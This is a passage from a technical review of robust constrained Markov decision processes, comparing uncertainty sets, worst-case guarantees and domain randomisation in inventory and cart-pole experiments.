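Bossens estimated the inventory model from 100 episodes of random ordering, each 100 periods long, and obtained radii between 0.3 and 0.9. These radii let the adversary move up to 15% to 45% of the probability, depending on the state-action pair. A store with 20 stock levels and 20 order sizes would get only 25 samples per pair from those 10,000 transitions, and its typical radius would be about 1.3, so Bossens's store probably had fewer pairs.

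The parameter $\delta$ sets the confidence of the guarantee but has little effect on the radius of the uncertainty set. Russel and colleagues, in the paper that introduced the RCMDP, call $\delta$ the confidence level and set it to 0.9, with 100 samples per state-action pair. In the formula, however, $\delta$ is the probability of failure, so a value of 0.9 gives only 10% confidence, and 90% confidence would require 0.1. In a store with 20 stock levels and 20 order sizes, that correction would increase the radius only from 0.63 to 0.67. The formal guarantee is therefore nearly worthless, although their policies faced almost the same adversary as they would have at 90% confidence.

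Even the smaller of these radii is well above the typical estimation error. Suppose demand has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, and there is enough stock to observe it in full. A rough calculation then puts the distribution estimated from 100 samples typically about 0.31 from the true one, less than half the Hoeffding radius. Some of the excess is necessary because the guarantee has to cover the worst estimate among 400 pairs, but some arises because the inequality is loose.

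Petrik and Russell tested how much of the problem came from $2^S$. If the experimenter knows in advance how the states rank by value, $S$ can replace $2^S$, and the logarithm becomes $\ln(S^2A/\delta)$. The radius falls from 0.67 to 0.48 in the small store and from 1.27 to 0.57 in the large one. Knowing the ranking is plausible for inventory, where an extra item on the shelf usually saves a later purchase. With the smaller radius, the adversary in the small store could still move 24% of the probability.

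### Sets from a posterior distribution

Petrik and Russell also construct sets by Bayesian inference. They start from a prior, a probability distribution over possible models, and update it with the log to obtain a posterior. They use the posterior mean as the nominal model. For each state-action pair, they then find a credible set, the smallest ball around the mean that contains the true next-state probabilities with posterior probability $1-\delta/(SA)$.

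The experimenter draws many models from the posterior, measures each one's distance from the mean, sorts the distances and uses the one at the required rank as the ball's radius. This calculation needs no general inequality. With 400 pairs and $\delta=0.1$, only one model in 4,000 may lie outside the ball, so locating its boundary takes many more than 4,000 draws per pair. Petrik and Russell drew 1,000, but their complete decision problems had at most 40 pairs.

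The benefit of Bayesian sets depends on the prior. With an almost uninformative prior, they improved only slightly on the Hoeffding sets in RiverSwim, a small benchmark that models swimming against a current. They did much better in an inventory test, in which a shop held five items and ordered none. Demand was normal with a known standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, and the prior for that mean was centred on 3. Because only the mean was unknown, each observation helped estimate the probability of every possible next stock level.

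The soft-robust method that Russel and colleagues tested on both problems uses a posterior without an uncertainty set, so it needs no radius, but it provides no worst-case guarantee.

### A valid guarantee without the true model

What a cautious seller wants is a policy and a figure $y$, as high as possible, that the policy's expected return will reach with probability $1-\delta$:

$$\max_{\pi,\,y}\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{P}\bigl[V_{\pi,P}(s_0)\ge y\bigr]\ge 1-\delta,$$

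where $P$ follows the posterior and $s_0$ is the starting state. The literature calls this the percentile criterion. Optimising it exactly is NP-hard, so Behzadian, Russel and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs*, solve a robust MDP instead and use its value as a lower bound on $y$. A set that contains the true model with probability $1-\delta$ makes the bound valid, but this condition is stricter than necessary.

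In the earlier example, three next states are worth 0, 5 and 10, with nominal probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. Suppose the true probabilities are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. They are 0.4 away from the nominal ones, so a ball of radius 0.1 doesn't contain them. The true and nominal expected values are both 5.5 because the errors cancel. The worst case in the ball is 5.0, which is still a correct lower bound on the true value.

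Petrik and Russell show that the set only has to satisfy

$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\hat V(s')\ \le\ \sum_{s'}P^*(s')\hat V(s')$$

for each state and the action chosen there, where $P^*$ is the true model and $\hat V$ is the robust value of the policy that the seller will use. A confidence region satisfies this inequality for every possible value function at once, and so protects the seller against errors in thousands of policies that nobody will adopt.

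$\hat V$ depends on the set, but the set should be fitted to $\hat V$, so Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF, alternates between the two. It starts with one candidate value function and finds, for each state-action pair, how low the expected next value could plausibly be under the posterior. It then places the smallest ball that contains a transition distribution with an expected next value that low, solves the robust MDP, and checks whether the balls meet the same condition for the resulting value function. If they don't, it adds that value function to the candidates and repeats. The algorithm may never finish, in which case the user can return to the ordinary credible sets for the pairs that fail the check.

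Petrik and Russell tested guarantees meant to fail 5% of the time on a single transition with five possible next states. The guarantees from Hoeffding and credible sets never failed, a sign that both were too conservative, while RSVF's failed about 5% of the time. But when Petrik and Russell tried two complete decision problems, no robust method's guarantee ever failed, so even RSVF was too conservative when many states were involved.

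*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2024) optimizes a percentile without constructing an explicit uncertainty set. For each action, the method computes the expected next value under every model drawn from the posterior and takes a low percentile of the results, such as the fifth. This percentile replaces the worst case in the robust Bellman update, which is otherwise unchanged.

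They also prove how much larger a credible set has to be. With plenty of data, there is at least one direction in which any credible set extends further than the set implied by their method, by a factor of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,\,1-\alpha}}}{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\alpha$ is now the chosen percentile, the numerator comes from the chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, and the denominator comes from the normal distribution. At the fifth percentile the factor is about 1.9 for five states, 4.0 for 30 and 6.7 for 100. A credible set has to enclose a whole vector of probabilities, which becomes harder as the vector gets longer, whereas the percentile method bounds a single average.

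Behzadian and colleagues and Lobo and colleagues both use an example that shows why an $L_1$ ball can be too conservative. A transition has three outcomes. Two have a reward of 0.25 and a mean probability of 0.48 each, and the third has a reward of −1 and a mean probability of 0.04. By direct calculation, the expected return is at least 0.15 in 80% of plausible models, though Lobo and colleagues give this figure as 0.17. The $L_1$ ball that contains 80% of the models has a radius of 0.277, and the worst expected return within it is only 0.025. Most of the uncertainty is about which of the two good outcomes is more common, which doesn't affect the return. The ball still has to be wide enough to cover that uncertainty, and this width also allows models in which the bad outcome is much more likely.

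### Weighted sets and the returns they guarantee

Changing the shape of the ball removes some of this waste. A weighted $L_1$ set limits $\sum_i w_i\,|P_i-\hat P_i|$ instead of the unweighted sum. In the example above, Behzadian and colleagues gave the costly outcome four times the weight of the others, which raised the guarantee to 0.16, about as high as the percentile criterion allows.

A bound on how much the robust MDP can lose justifies the change. The span of a set is the difference between the highest and lowest expected next value that its models produce. The guaranteed return falls short of the best possible $y$ by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest span. With $\gamma=0.99$ the multiplier is 100, so even a modest reduction in span can matter a lot. The volume of the set, which earlier work tried to minimise, doesn't appear in the bound.

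The procedure first solves the nominal problem to get approximate values $z_i$ for the next states. For $L_1$ sets, Russel and colleagues, in their work on weighted sets, derive the weights

$$w_i=\frac{|z_i-\lambda|}{\sqrt{\sum_j (z_j-\lambda)^2}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a reference value, such as the midpoint between the highest and lowest $z$. Next states with extreme values get the largest weights. The last step recomputes the radius, because changing the weights alone could leave the true model outside the set more often than $\delta$ allows.

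Russel and colleagues compared the returns that such sets guarantee on both problems, using 100 samples for each state and action. An $L_\infty$ set limits the largest change in any one probability instead of the sum of the changes, and a Bernstein bound, unlike Hoeffding's, accounts for variance. The figures below are for 95% confidence.

| Set | Inventory, unweighted | Inventory, weighted | Cart-pole, unweighted | Cart-pole, weighted |
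|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian $L_1$ | 295 | 419 | 23.9 | 26.4 |
| Bayesian $L_\infty$ | 158 | 251 | 23.6 | 26.2 |
| Hoeffding $L_1$ | 184 | 233 | 3.5 | 24.7 |
| Bernstein $L_1$ | 110 | 186 | 1.8 | 24.2 |
| Hoeffding $L_\infty$ | 124 | 242 | 22.9 | 26.0 |

Weights improved every guarantee. On inventory, the best set's guarantee was more than twice that of the unweighted Hoeffding $L_1$ set that the RCMDP experiments later used. Lowering the confidence level to 50% raised the best inventory guarantee only from 419 to 433, so the caution comes mostly from the kind of set rather than the confidence level.

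Russel and colleagues grouped the continuous cart-pole states into a grid of 200 cells and defined the uncertainty sets over those cells. If every cell counts as a possible next state, 100 samples give a Hoeffding radius of about 1.72, which lets the adversary move 86% of the probability at each step. That would explain a guarantee of 3.5.

These numbers are lower bounds computed from the sets, and a policy may earn much more than its guarantee. Some of the bounds may also be too high. Russel and colleagues' listing of the Bayesian algorithm doesn't divide $\delta$ among the pairs, and their new bounds for weighted sets also cover one pair at a time. If the experiments followed these formulas, the 95% confidence applies to each pair separately, not to the whole model.

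Behzadian and colleagues (conference version 2021) do divide $\delta$ among the pairs. They report each guarantee relative to the best return under the nominal model. The results below are converted to percentages of that return.

| Set | Inventory, unweighted | Inventory, weighted | Cart-pole, unweighted | Cart-pole, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian $L_1$ | 3% | 10% | 23% | 88% |
| Bayesian $L_\infty$ | 2% | 13% | 24% | 81% |
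| Hoeffding $L_1$ | −5% | 1% | 22% | 23% |
| Hoeffding $L_\infty$ | −5% | 4% | 22% | 31% |

Weighting the Hoeffding $L_1$ set no longer gives a large gain on cart-pole, but weighting a Bayesian set still makes the cart-pole guarantee useful. On inventory management, even the best set's guarantee is only 13% of what the nominal model predicts.

### Stock from nowhere

The negative inventory guarantees suggest that the uncertainty set includes models that could not describe a real shop. A seller who starts with an empty store and never orders anything earns exactly zero, whatever the demand, so the guaranteed return could not fall below zero if the set contained only models of a real shop. Assuming the store starts empty, as it does in the earlier experiments of Russel and colleagues, the figure of −5% must come from models in which stock appears without being ordered.

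An ordinary $L_1$ ball contains many models with impossible transitions. If the store has 4 items and orders none, the next stock level must be between 0 and 4. But the ball around the estimated probabilities doesn't limit which stock levels can gain probability, so it includes models in which the stock jumps to 19 items. Lobo and colleagues found that policies trained on Hoeffding sets scored exactly zero on their inventory problem, the same as a seller who never orders.

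The remedy is to allow only possible next states. Behzadian and colleagues do this by giving impossible transitions an infinite weight. Excluding impossible states also shrinks the ball, because the formula then counts only groups of possible states. For the shop with 4 items and no order, five next states remain, and the radius falls from 0.67 to 0.49. Bossens made this change in a navigation task but not in the inventory task. In the navigation task, a robot on a grid can stay where it is or move to one of four neighbouring cells. Bossens suggests adding "realism constraints" to the sets in future work.

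The rules of the problem, and not the log alone, should determine which transitions are treated as impossible. In some of their comparisons, Petrik and Russell ruled out every transition missing from the data to make the Hoeffding sets less cautious. With a mean demand of 8 and a standard deviation of 3, a store with 19 items has about a 0.4% chance of selling 16 or more in a day. A log of 100 days misses this event about two times in three. If the set then treats the event as impossible, it excludes the true model, however large its radius.

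Even when the next states are restricted, the adversary's choices don't resemble changes in demand. In Bossens's version, the reward for a given stock and order is the expected profit under the original demand distribution, so the adversary can change the next stock level but not that reward. Since stock on the shelf is valuable, the most damaging change is to empty the shelf while sales revenue stays the same, as if the stock had been stolen. When demand really falls, revenue drops and unsold stock stays in the store.

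Under the base-stock rule with a level of 13, an adversary who can move a third of the probability takes it from the days with the most leftover stock, when about 8 items are left on average. The seller loses about 2.8 items per period, worth 6.8, out of a profit of about 11.6. A policy trained against this adversary learns to carry less stock, which is a sensible response to theft but may be a poor one to uncertain demand, since running out costs much more than overstocking at these prices.

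Rectangularity adds another distortion, because it lets the adversary vary demand with the stock level. Lobo and colleagues say the main limitation of their method is that it ignores links between errors in different states and actions, as do the robust MDPs they set out to improve. Petrik and Russell expect non-rectangular sets to be less conservative.

Treating the pairs separately also wastes data. With 100 samples for each of 400 pairs, the log contains 40,000 observations of the same demand distribution, but each ball uses only its own 100. If the seller always recorded demand in full and pooled the records, the same inequality, applied once to a distribution over 20 possible demand levels, would give a radius of 0.028 instead of 0.67. In practice the gain is smaller, because a seller who runs out of stock doesn't see how many more customers would have bought.

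### Sets placed on demand

Pooling the data places the uncertainty on demand, and the stock equation then determines the next stock level. For any demand distribution in the set, that level is still $\max(0,\ s+a-D)$, so stock cannot appear without being ordered. Revenue and leftover stock also remain linked, as they would be in a shop, because both depend on the same demand.

Operations researchers have worked this way since Scarf's 1958 treatment of the newsvendor problem. Scarf assumed that the seller knows the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of demand but not the shape of the distribution. If a missed sale costs $u$ and an unsold item costs $o$, the order with the best worst-case profit is

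$$y=\mu+\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\sqrt{\frac{u}{o}}-\sqrt{\frac{o}{u}}\right).$$

The formula also works for the repeated problem with immediate delivery. With $\mu=8$, $\sigma=3$, $u=1.50$ and $o=0.055$, it gives a level of about 15.5, compared with 13.4 when demand is normal. The least favourable distribution has 7.4 customers on most days and about 24 on one day in 28. Though unusual, this pattern could describe a shop with an occasional bulk buyer.

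At this level, average profit is at least $u\mu-\sigma\sqrt{uo}\approx11.1$ per period under every distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The best possible profit under normal demand is 11.6, so the guarantee is about 96% of the nominal return, whereas the best inventory set of Behzadian and colleagues guaranteed 13%. The comparison isn't fair, since their demand is more variable and Scarf's seller is given the exact mean and standard deviation. But allowing for an uncertain mean lowers profit only moderately. From 100 full observations, the seller knows the mean to within about 0.6 items with 95% confidence, and an error of that size costs about 0.9 per period, or 8% of the profit.

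With these prices, uncertainty about the shape of demand hardly affects the decision. The ordinary level of 13.4 guarantees 11.10 per period, almost the same as the 11.14 from Scarf's level. The seller most needs to know the mean, but a Hoeffding ball constrains it only very loosely. When the store is well stocked, a radius of 0.67 allows mean demand to shift by up to about 2.6 items, while the standard error of the mean from the same 100 observations is 0.3.

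Distributionally robust inventory control grew from Scarf's approach and extends it to many periods and other sets of distributions. Some sets fix only a few moments, such as the mean and variance. Others include every distribution within a given distance of the observed one. The Wasserstein distance suits demand better than the $L_1$ distance because it accounts for how far probability moves. Turning a day with 8 customers into one with 20 uses twelve times as much of a Wasserstein radius as turning it into one with 9, whereas both changes use the same amount of an $L_1$ radius. A Wasserstein radius is also easy to interpret, since a radius of 0.6 keeps mean demand within 0.6 items of the estimate.

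If the adversary can choose a new demand distribution from the same set each period, and orders arrive immediately with no fixed ordering cost, a base-stock policy remains optimal and only its level changes. If the unknown distribution must stay the same every period, the set is no longer rectangular and the robust Bellman update does not give the exact answer. For one product, an experimenter can still test each base-stock level under many demand distributions and choose the level whose worst result is best.

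An uncertainty set for demand assumes that the stock equation is right, so it does not protect against theft, spoilage, miscounted stock or short deliveries. A ball around the transition probabilities can include all of these. A seller concerned about them could add each one to the model with its own range, estimated from stock checks and delivery records.

Cart-pole allows the same choice. Its equations of motion correspond to the stock equation, and the pole's length and mass correspond to the demand distribution. A set defined by ranges for these constants contains only systems that obey Newton's laws. If the adversary must choose the constants once per episode, the pole also stays the same length at every angle.

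## Choosing perturbation ranges by hand

Cart-pole researchers rarely estimate these constants from data. Most choose how far the model may be wrong, train against errors of that size and test on some of them. This avoids the enormous sets that the Hoeffding formula produces. But nobody can give the probability that a hand-picked range contains the real system, so the range's value depends on what the researcher varies and by how much.

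### Ranges for physical constants

Derman, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Reinforcement Learning*, varied the length of the pole. They built the uncertainty set from 15 lengths drawn from a normal distribution centred on the nominal length, 0.75. They do not report the distribution's spread. The extremes also depend on chance, since the longest of 15 draws lies on average 1.7 standard deviations above the centre but typically varies by about half a standard deviation between samples. Two laboratories that followed the same procedure could therefore train against noticeably different worst cases.

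The experiment compared four versions of the deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that estimates the value of each action. The first was the plain DQN. The second, a robust DQN, used the worst of the 15 lengths in every update. The third had no protection against model error but added an exploration bonus, which favours actions whose values are still uncertain. The fourth, Derman and colleagues' DQN-URBE, combined the worst case with the bonus.

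The robust DQN coped with other pole lengths but did poorly at the nominal one. The version with only the bonus was the most sensitive to changes in length. DQN-URBE did best at the nominal length and on longer poles. It also used a fixed set of 15 lengths, so a better range can't explain its advantage. The robust DQN had visited only a narrow span of cart positions and pole angles, so some of its apparent caution may have been poor exploration.

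Derman and colleagues also let both robust methods converge and then lengthened the pole to 1.25 while training continued. DQN-URBE had converged more slowly, but it recovered and reached the maximum reward, whereas the robust DQN never returned to its best level. This measures how well a method relearns, which is different from how well a finished policy balances a new pole.

Some ranges for physical constants are much too wide to be measurement errors. For an experiment on a real cart-pole, *Distilled Domain Randomization* (2021) draws the pole's length from a normal distribution with a mean of 16.8 cm and a standard deviation of 3.4 cm, although a ruler can measure it to the millimetre. The standard deviation is 10% for gravity, which differs by only about 0.5% between the equator and the poles, and 25% for the gear ratio, which the number of teeth on the gears fixes exactly.

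Such ranges can still be useful. A wrong gear ratio changes how strongly the motor pushes, as does a worn motor or a weak power supply. Varying the gear ratio can therefore stand in for faults like these, which the simulator leaves out and nobody has listed. A policy that works across the whole range has shown some general robustness, but its designer can't say which real faults it will withstand.

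### A box around the next state

Other experiments put the range on the next state instead of the constants. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Gradient for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proposed transition models with a few adjustable parameters, so that robust training could handle continuous states. Bossens and Nitanda took their cart-pole set from that work. If $\mu(s,a)$ is the next state according to the usual equations, the altered model draws it from

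$$s'\sim\mathcal N\bigl((1+\delta)\,\mu(s,a),\ \Sigma\bigr),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the small noise described earlier and $\delta$ holds one number for each state variable. The limits are ±0.005 for the cart's position and the pole's angle, and ±0.05 for the two velocities. During training, the adversary shifts $\delta$ in whichever direction makes the policy do worse, and the software moves any value that leaves this box back to the nearest limit.

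Small percentages can have a large effect because they apply at every step of 0.02 seconds. When the cart is 2 metres from the centre, a change of 0.5% moves it by 1 cm in one step, as if it were travelling 0.5 m/s faster. At the centre, the same $\delta$ doesn't move it. No single change of mass, length or friction has this effect, because the simulator computes the next position as $x+\tau\dot x$, which contains none of those constants. They can affect the position only later, through the velocity. The size of this error also depends on where the middle of the track is, whereas the laws of motion don't.

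The limits on velocity are partly realistic. Without the pushes, a change of −5% per step would halve the cart's speed in about 14 steps, much as strong friction would. A change of +5% would double the speed in about the same time, which friction could not do.

The hardest corner of the box is a severe test for the pole. When the angle and angular velocity are both at their upper limits, the linear equations make an unpushed pole fall about as fast as a pole of half the normal length. Each push would also turn a real pole of that length twice as much, which helps the controller, but in the box the pushes are barely stronger than normal.

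Although the box includes carts that could not exist, it leaves out some ordinary errors. When the pole is at rest, its angular velocity after the next step is inversely proportional to its length. A pole carelessly built 10% longer than expected lowers that velocity by 9%, which is outside the 5% limit.

The box is more realistic than the sets in the previous section in one respect, which is that a single $\delta$ applies in every state. The set therefore isn't rectangular. Wang and colleagues present models with shared parameters as a way beyond rectangular sets, but their guarantee that the adversary finds the worst model assumes a rectangular set. The convergence theorems of Bossens and Nitanda make the same assumption, so they don't strictly cover this cart-pole experiment.

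For three-product inventory, Bossens and Nitanda apply the box to six weights. The mean next stock of each product is a weighted sum of two features, each a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at one combination of stocks and orders and falls towards 0 away from it. The nominal weights are between 1.5 and 2.5 in size, and each may change by up to $\kappa=0.5$, which is 20% to 33% of its nominal size.

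Because neither feature can exceed 1, the box shifts a product's mean next stock by less than one unit, while the random noise has a standard deviation of one unit. Far from the centres of the features, the shift is almost zero. With 12 units of the first product on the shelf, the model's mean next stock for that product is within 0.01 of zero, whatever the seller orders, and the adversary can change it by less than 0.001. In a real shop, those 12 units would not disappear overnight, and demand would still be uncertain when the shelf was full. The box does not include errors in estimating how many customers will come.

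### What a range chosen for difficulty can show

Bossens and Nitanda made the problem harder by widening Wang and colleagues' perturbation box fivefold. They also shortened the episodes because the policy could not otherwise satisfy the speed constraint. Neither change was based on measurements of a real cart.

A range chosen by hand can be used to compare algorithms, and the comparison is fair as long as every algorithm is tested on the same range. If a task is so easy that every algorithm reaches the maximum score, a wider range may reveal differences between them. A hand-chosen range can't show how large an error a policy would tolerate on a physical machine, because no measurement corresponds to multiplying a velocity by 1.05 every 0.02 seconds.

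Which method performs best may also depend on the width of the range, because a cautious method loses return when errors are small and gains return when they are large. Choosing a single width may therefore decide the result. Training at several widths, such as one, two and five times the original, would show how wide the range must be before the extra caution improves return.

The length of the adversary's practice runs also matters. On cart-pole, Bossens and Nitanda limit them to 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. If these runs start with the pole near upright, as in the standard task, almost any policy that can balance the pole earns the full reward under every model in the box, so the adversary can learn almost nothing from the reward. With the speed constraint, it can still learn which errors make the cart faster, but methods trained on reward alone may face a much weaker adversary than the width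 of the box suggests.

### Where the tests fall inside the range

After training, Bossens and Nitanda use a distortion level $x$ between 0 and 1 to set the size of the error. If $\kappa_i$ is the limit for parameter $i$, the cart-pole tests use

$$\delta_i=\pm x^2\kappa_i,\qquad x=0,\ 0.1,\ 0.2,\ \ldots,\ 1.$$

Squaring $x$ puts most of the tests close to the nominal model. At a distortion of 0.5, the parameters have moved only a quarter of the way to the edge. The average over the 11 levels is

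$$\frac{0+0.01+0.04+\cdots+0.81+1}{11}=0.35,$$

so the average test is 35% of the way to the edge, and its velocity error is 1.75% per step instead of 5%. Five of the 11 levels, from 0 to 0.4, would fit inside the original, narrower box. At level 0, the 16 combinations of plus and minus signs are all the same nominal model, which therefore accounts for 16 of the 176 test environments.

A mean score over this grid mostly reflects performance under mild errors. That is reasonable if small errors are more common in practice, but a reader who sees "averaged over the uncertainty set" would probably expect a harsher test. Separate scores for each error level are more informative, and Bossens and Nitanda plot them.

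The tests also stay within the set of models that training was supposed to cover, even at $x=1$. Mankowitz and colleagues, by contrast, tested both inside and outside the training range. Bossens and Nitanda recognise that performance beyond the set is of interest and suggest measuring it indirectly with a version of the penalised return that also gives credit for staying well within the constraint. Raising $x$ to 1.5 would test performance beyond the set directly, without new training. This would put the parameters at 2.25 times their limits and show whether performance declines gradually or collapses.

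### Contamination sets

Some uncertainty sets have no physical parameter. In a contamination set, the nominal model applies with probability $1-R$ at each step, and with probability $R$ the adversary may send the system to any state. The researcher chooses only $R$. Bossens and Nitanda list a 2022 RCMDP method by Wang, Miao and Zou that uses such sets.

The adversary always picks the state with the lowest value, whatever the current state and action. The robust Bellman equation becomes

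$$V(s)=\max_a\Bigl[r(s,a)+\gamma(1-R)\sum_{s'}\hat P_{s,a}(s')V(s')\Bigr]+\gamma R\,\min_{s'}V(s').$$

The last term is the same for every action, so it can't affect any decision. Removing it leaves the ordinary equation with a discount factor of $\gamma(1-R)$. Wang and colleagues cite this equivalence as a limitation of these sets.

With $\gamma=0.99$ and $R=0.1$, the new discount factor is 0.891. On cart-pole, a reward 20 steps away then counts for 10% of an immediate one instead of 82%. In the inventory problem, if the reward is the expected profit under nominal demand, the critical ratio falls from 0.965 to

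$$\frac{1.50}{4.02-0.891\times2.49}\approx0.83,$$

and the best base-stock level falls from 13.4 to about 10.9. The seller carries less stock only because the future matters less. A seller who simply became more impatient would do the same, so a policy trained on this set has learned nothing specific about errors in demand.

### Optimal-transport sets

In *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees*, Queeney, Ozcan and colleagues (2023) wanted to protect against errors that nobody can describe in advance. Their set contains every model close to the nominal one, where closeness depends on how much probability has to move and how far. The Wasserstein distance is a special case.

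They prove that the worst model in such a set can be found by moving each observed next state. For a state $s$ followed by $\hat s'$, the moved state is

$$s+(1+\delta)(\hat s'-s).$$

Here $\delta$ multiplies the change in the state, not the state itself. The researcher chooses its typical size, and Queeney and colleagues use 2%, with a cap of 4%. A cart 2 metres from the centre, moving at 0.5 m/s, travels 1 cm in 0.02 seconds, and a 2% perturbation changes that distance by 0.2 mm. The Gaussian box could move the same cart by 1 cm. Moving the centre of the track also does not change the optimal-transport perturbation.

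One small neural network learns the perturbations that reduce the reward most, and another learns those that raise the constraint cost most. Both work on transitions the training software has already recorded. The method therefore needs no simulator with adjustable constants, and the two adversarial networks never interfere with the cart while it runs.

### Averaging over a range instead

Domain randomisation, the most common way to prepare a simulated policy for a real robot, also begins with a range of models. It draws a new model from the range for each episode and maximises the average return, so the policy aims for

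$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb E_{P\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[V_{\pi,P}(s)\bigr]$$

instead of the best worst case, where $\mathcal D$ is the chosen distribution of models. Suppose one policy scores 100 on nine pole lengths and 0 on a tenth, while another scores 85 on all ten. The first has the higher average, 90 against 85, and domain randomisation prefers it. Worst-case training prefers the second. Averaging also makes a very wide range less damaging, because a rare extreme model has only a small share of the total.

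Queeney and colleagues compared the two approaches on five tasks from the Real-World RL suite. One was cart-pole swing-up with a limit on the cart's position, and the others used walking robots. The policy was allowed to break the limit on at most 100 of 1,000 steps. For cart-pole, the tests varied the pole's length between 0.75 and 1.25, around a nominal 1.0. Domain randomisation varied the length during training between 0.875 and 1.125, the middle half of the test range. An extra version of domain randomisation varied the pole's mass instead, while the tests still varied its length.

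The table averages all five tasks. Reward and constraint-cost are relative to ordinary safe training on the nominal model.

| Training method | Tests that met the constraint | Reward | Constraint-cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Domain randomisation, wrong constant | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Domain randomisation, right constant | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Optimal-transport perturbations | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 |
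| Adversary chooses 5% of actions | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |
| Adversary chooses 10% of actions | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 |

Randomising the right constant gave the highest reward, but the policy still violated the constraint in about a quarter of the tests, as one would expect from a method that optimises average performance. Randomising the wrong constant hardly helped. Queeney and colleagues chose the wrong constant deliberately, but a researcher who doesn't know how the real machine will differ from the simulation could easily make the same choice by accident.

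Most of the cart-pole tests probably lay outside the optimal-transport set. Under the standard equations, a pole at rest that is 25% longer gains 20% less angular velocity per step, which is five times the largest perturbation used in training. The formal guarantee doesn't cover such a pole, so the 87% is evidence that small, general perturbations can protect against larger, specific errors, not confirmation of the theorem. Queeney and colleagues chose the 2% themselves, and they acknowledge that users must also set the radius and the transport cost without making the policy too cautious.

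### Fitting the range to a measured system

Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019), in *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, observed that earlier work had tuned the randomisation distributions by hand. They found that the choice of distribution had a major effect on how well policies performed after transfer from simulation to real robots, and that the distribution could be optimised for that performance. Optimising it requires results from the target system, which a designer who wants the first real trial to succeed doesn't have.

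*Crossing The Gap* (2020) uses a modest amount of real data to set the ranges but none to train the policies. The researchers run one policy several times on the real robot and equally often in the randomised simulator. They then compare plots of the paths by eye and adjust the ranges until the simulated paths vary about as much as the real ones. This is slow, because the effect of each parameter depends on all the others, and some combinations make the simulator behave so badly that training suffers.

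Matching the spread can also miss constant errors. If a real pole is always 5% longer than the designer believes, the error is the same in every run and adds nothing to the variation between runs, so the designer has to compare the average paths too. A seller could make both comparisons with existing records by running last year's ordering rule in the simulator and checking whether the average and spread of simulated profits match the accounts.

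*Auto-Tuned Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2021) automates the adjustment, using a classifier during training to help move the simulator's parameters towards those of the target system. In one set of tests, a second simulator stood in for the real world, and every parameter started at either half or twice its true value. The method matched or beat domain randomisation around the wrong values in every environment, and did at least as well as a model that predicted the parameters directly. These tests were favourable in one respect, because some setting of the parameters reproduced the target exactly, which may not be possible for a real cart with slack in its gears.

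For a cart-pole, careful measurement may be enough. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, modelled their laboratory cart with 13 constants, including the motor's resistance and the friction at the hinge. They trained a balancing policy on that single model, without a perturbation range. On the real cart, the policy kept the pole up after taps that tilted it by up to 14 degrees. This fits the earlier calculation that four fixed weights can balance poles of very different lengths. For balancing alone, a wide range of pole lengths may protect against an error that a good controller already tolerates.

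Swing-up was harder. A policy trained in a similar way broke one of the cart's plastic wheels in less than two seconds, because it switched the motor between −10 and +10 volts in under a twentieth of a second. Xu and Tran then used a sensitivity analysis to decide which constants to randomise. They drew values evenly from intervals around the nominal ones and gradually widened the intervals during training. They also added a filter to smooth the voltage. With these changes, the policy in every experiment swung the pole up far enough for the balancing controller to take over. The first model had placed no limit on how fast the voltage could change, and the filter dealt with this fault, which a range of masses or lengths doesn't describe.

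## What worst-case training has achieved on these problems

Robust training involves choosing an uncertainty set and then finding a policy that does well under the worst models in that set. The reward and the constraint often have different worst models, and the algorithms written for RCMDPs since 2020 differ mainly in how they handle this. These algorithms do better in some tests, but a non-robust method with the same constraint often does about as well.

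### A policy gradient with a hostile simulator

Russel and colleagues published the first RCMDP algorithm in October 2020. It is an ordinary policy gradient method whose simulator always draws from the worst model. Each episode has four steps in terms of rewards.

1. The policy picks an action $a$ in state $s$. The software finds the worst next-state probabilities in the $L_1$ ball for that pair and draws the next state from them.
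2. At the end of the episode, the software works backwards and computes the discounted reward $G$ and the discounted constraint-cost $C$ that followed each action.
3. It changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ by $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(G-\lambda C)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(a\mid s)$. This makes an action more likely if $G$ exceeds $\lambda C$ and less likely otherwise.
4. It changes the multiplier by $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta'(C-d)$, where $\eta'$ is a smaller step size than $\eta$.

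The budget $d$ appears only in the last step, so it affects the policy only through $\lambda$. With suitable step sizes, the method converges to a local solution, which may not be the best one.

The paper minimises costs, but its published pseudocode picks the model with the lowest cost and then moves the policy towards higher cost, so anyone who uses it should check the signs.

In the paper's only figure, the inventory plot discussed earlier, the non-robust version had a slightly higher expected return than the two robust ones. Russel and colleagues expected this because the robust versions prepare for a worst case that may not occur. They didn't say what the constraint was or report any constraint costs, so the figure can't show whether the policy stayed within its budget.

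### One worst case for reward and constraint together

Bossens found three weaknesses in this method. It protects either the reward or the constraint, while the policy is trained on a mixture of the two. It also presents the worst case from the first episode, before the policy has learned anything. Finally, one wrong estimate can change the simulator abruptly. If the software wrongly rates a harmless state as the worst one, the adversary raises the probability of moving there from every state and action at once.

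The simpler of the two remedies is the worst case for the Lagrangian, introduced earlier, which ranks the next states by $\hat V-\lambda\hat C$. Suppose one stock level has a value of 500 and a constraint-cost of 4, and another has a value of 480 and a constraint-cost of 2. An adversary that minimizes only value moves probability to the second. If $\lambda=50$, the Lagrangian is 300 for the first and 380 for the second, so an adversary that minimizes the Lagrangian moves probability to the first.

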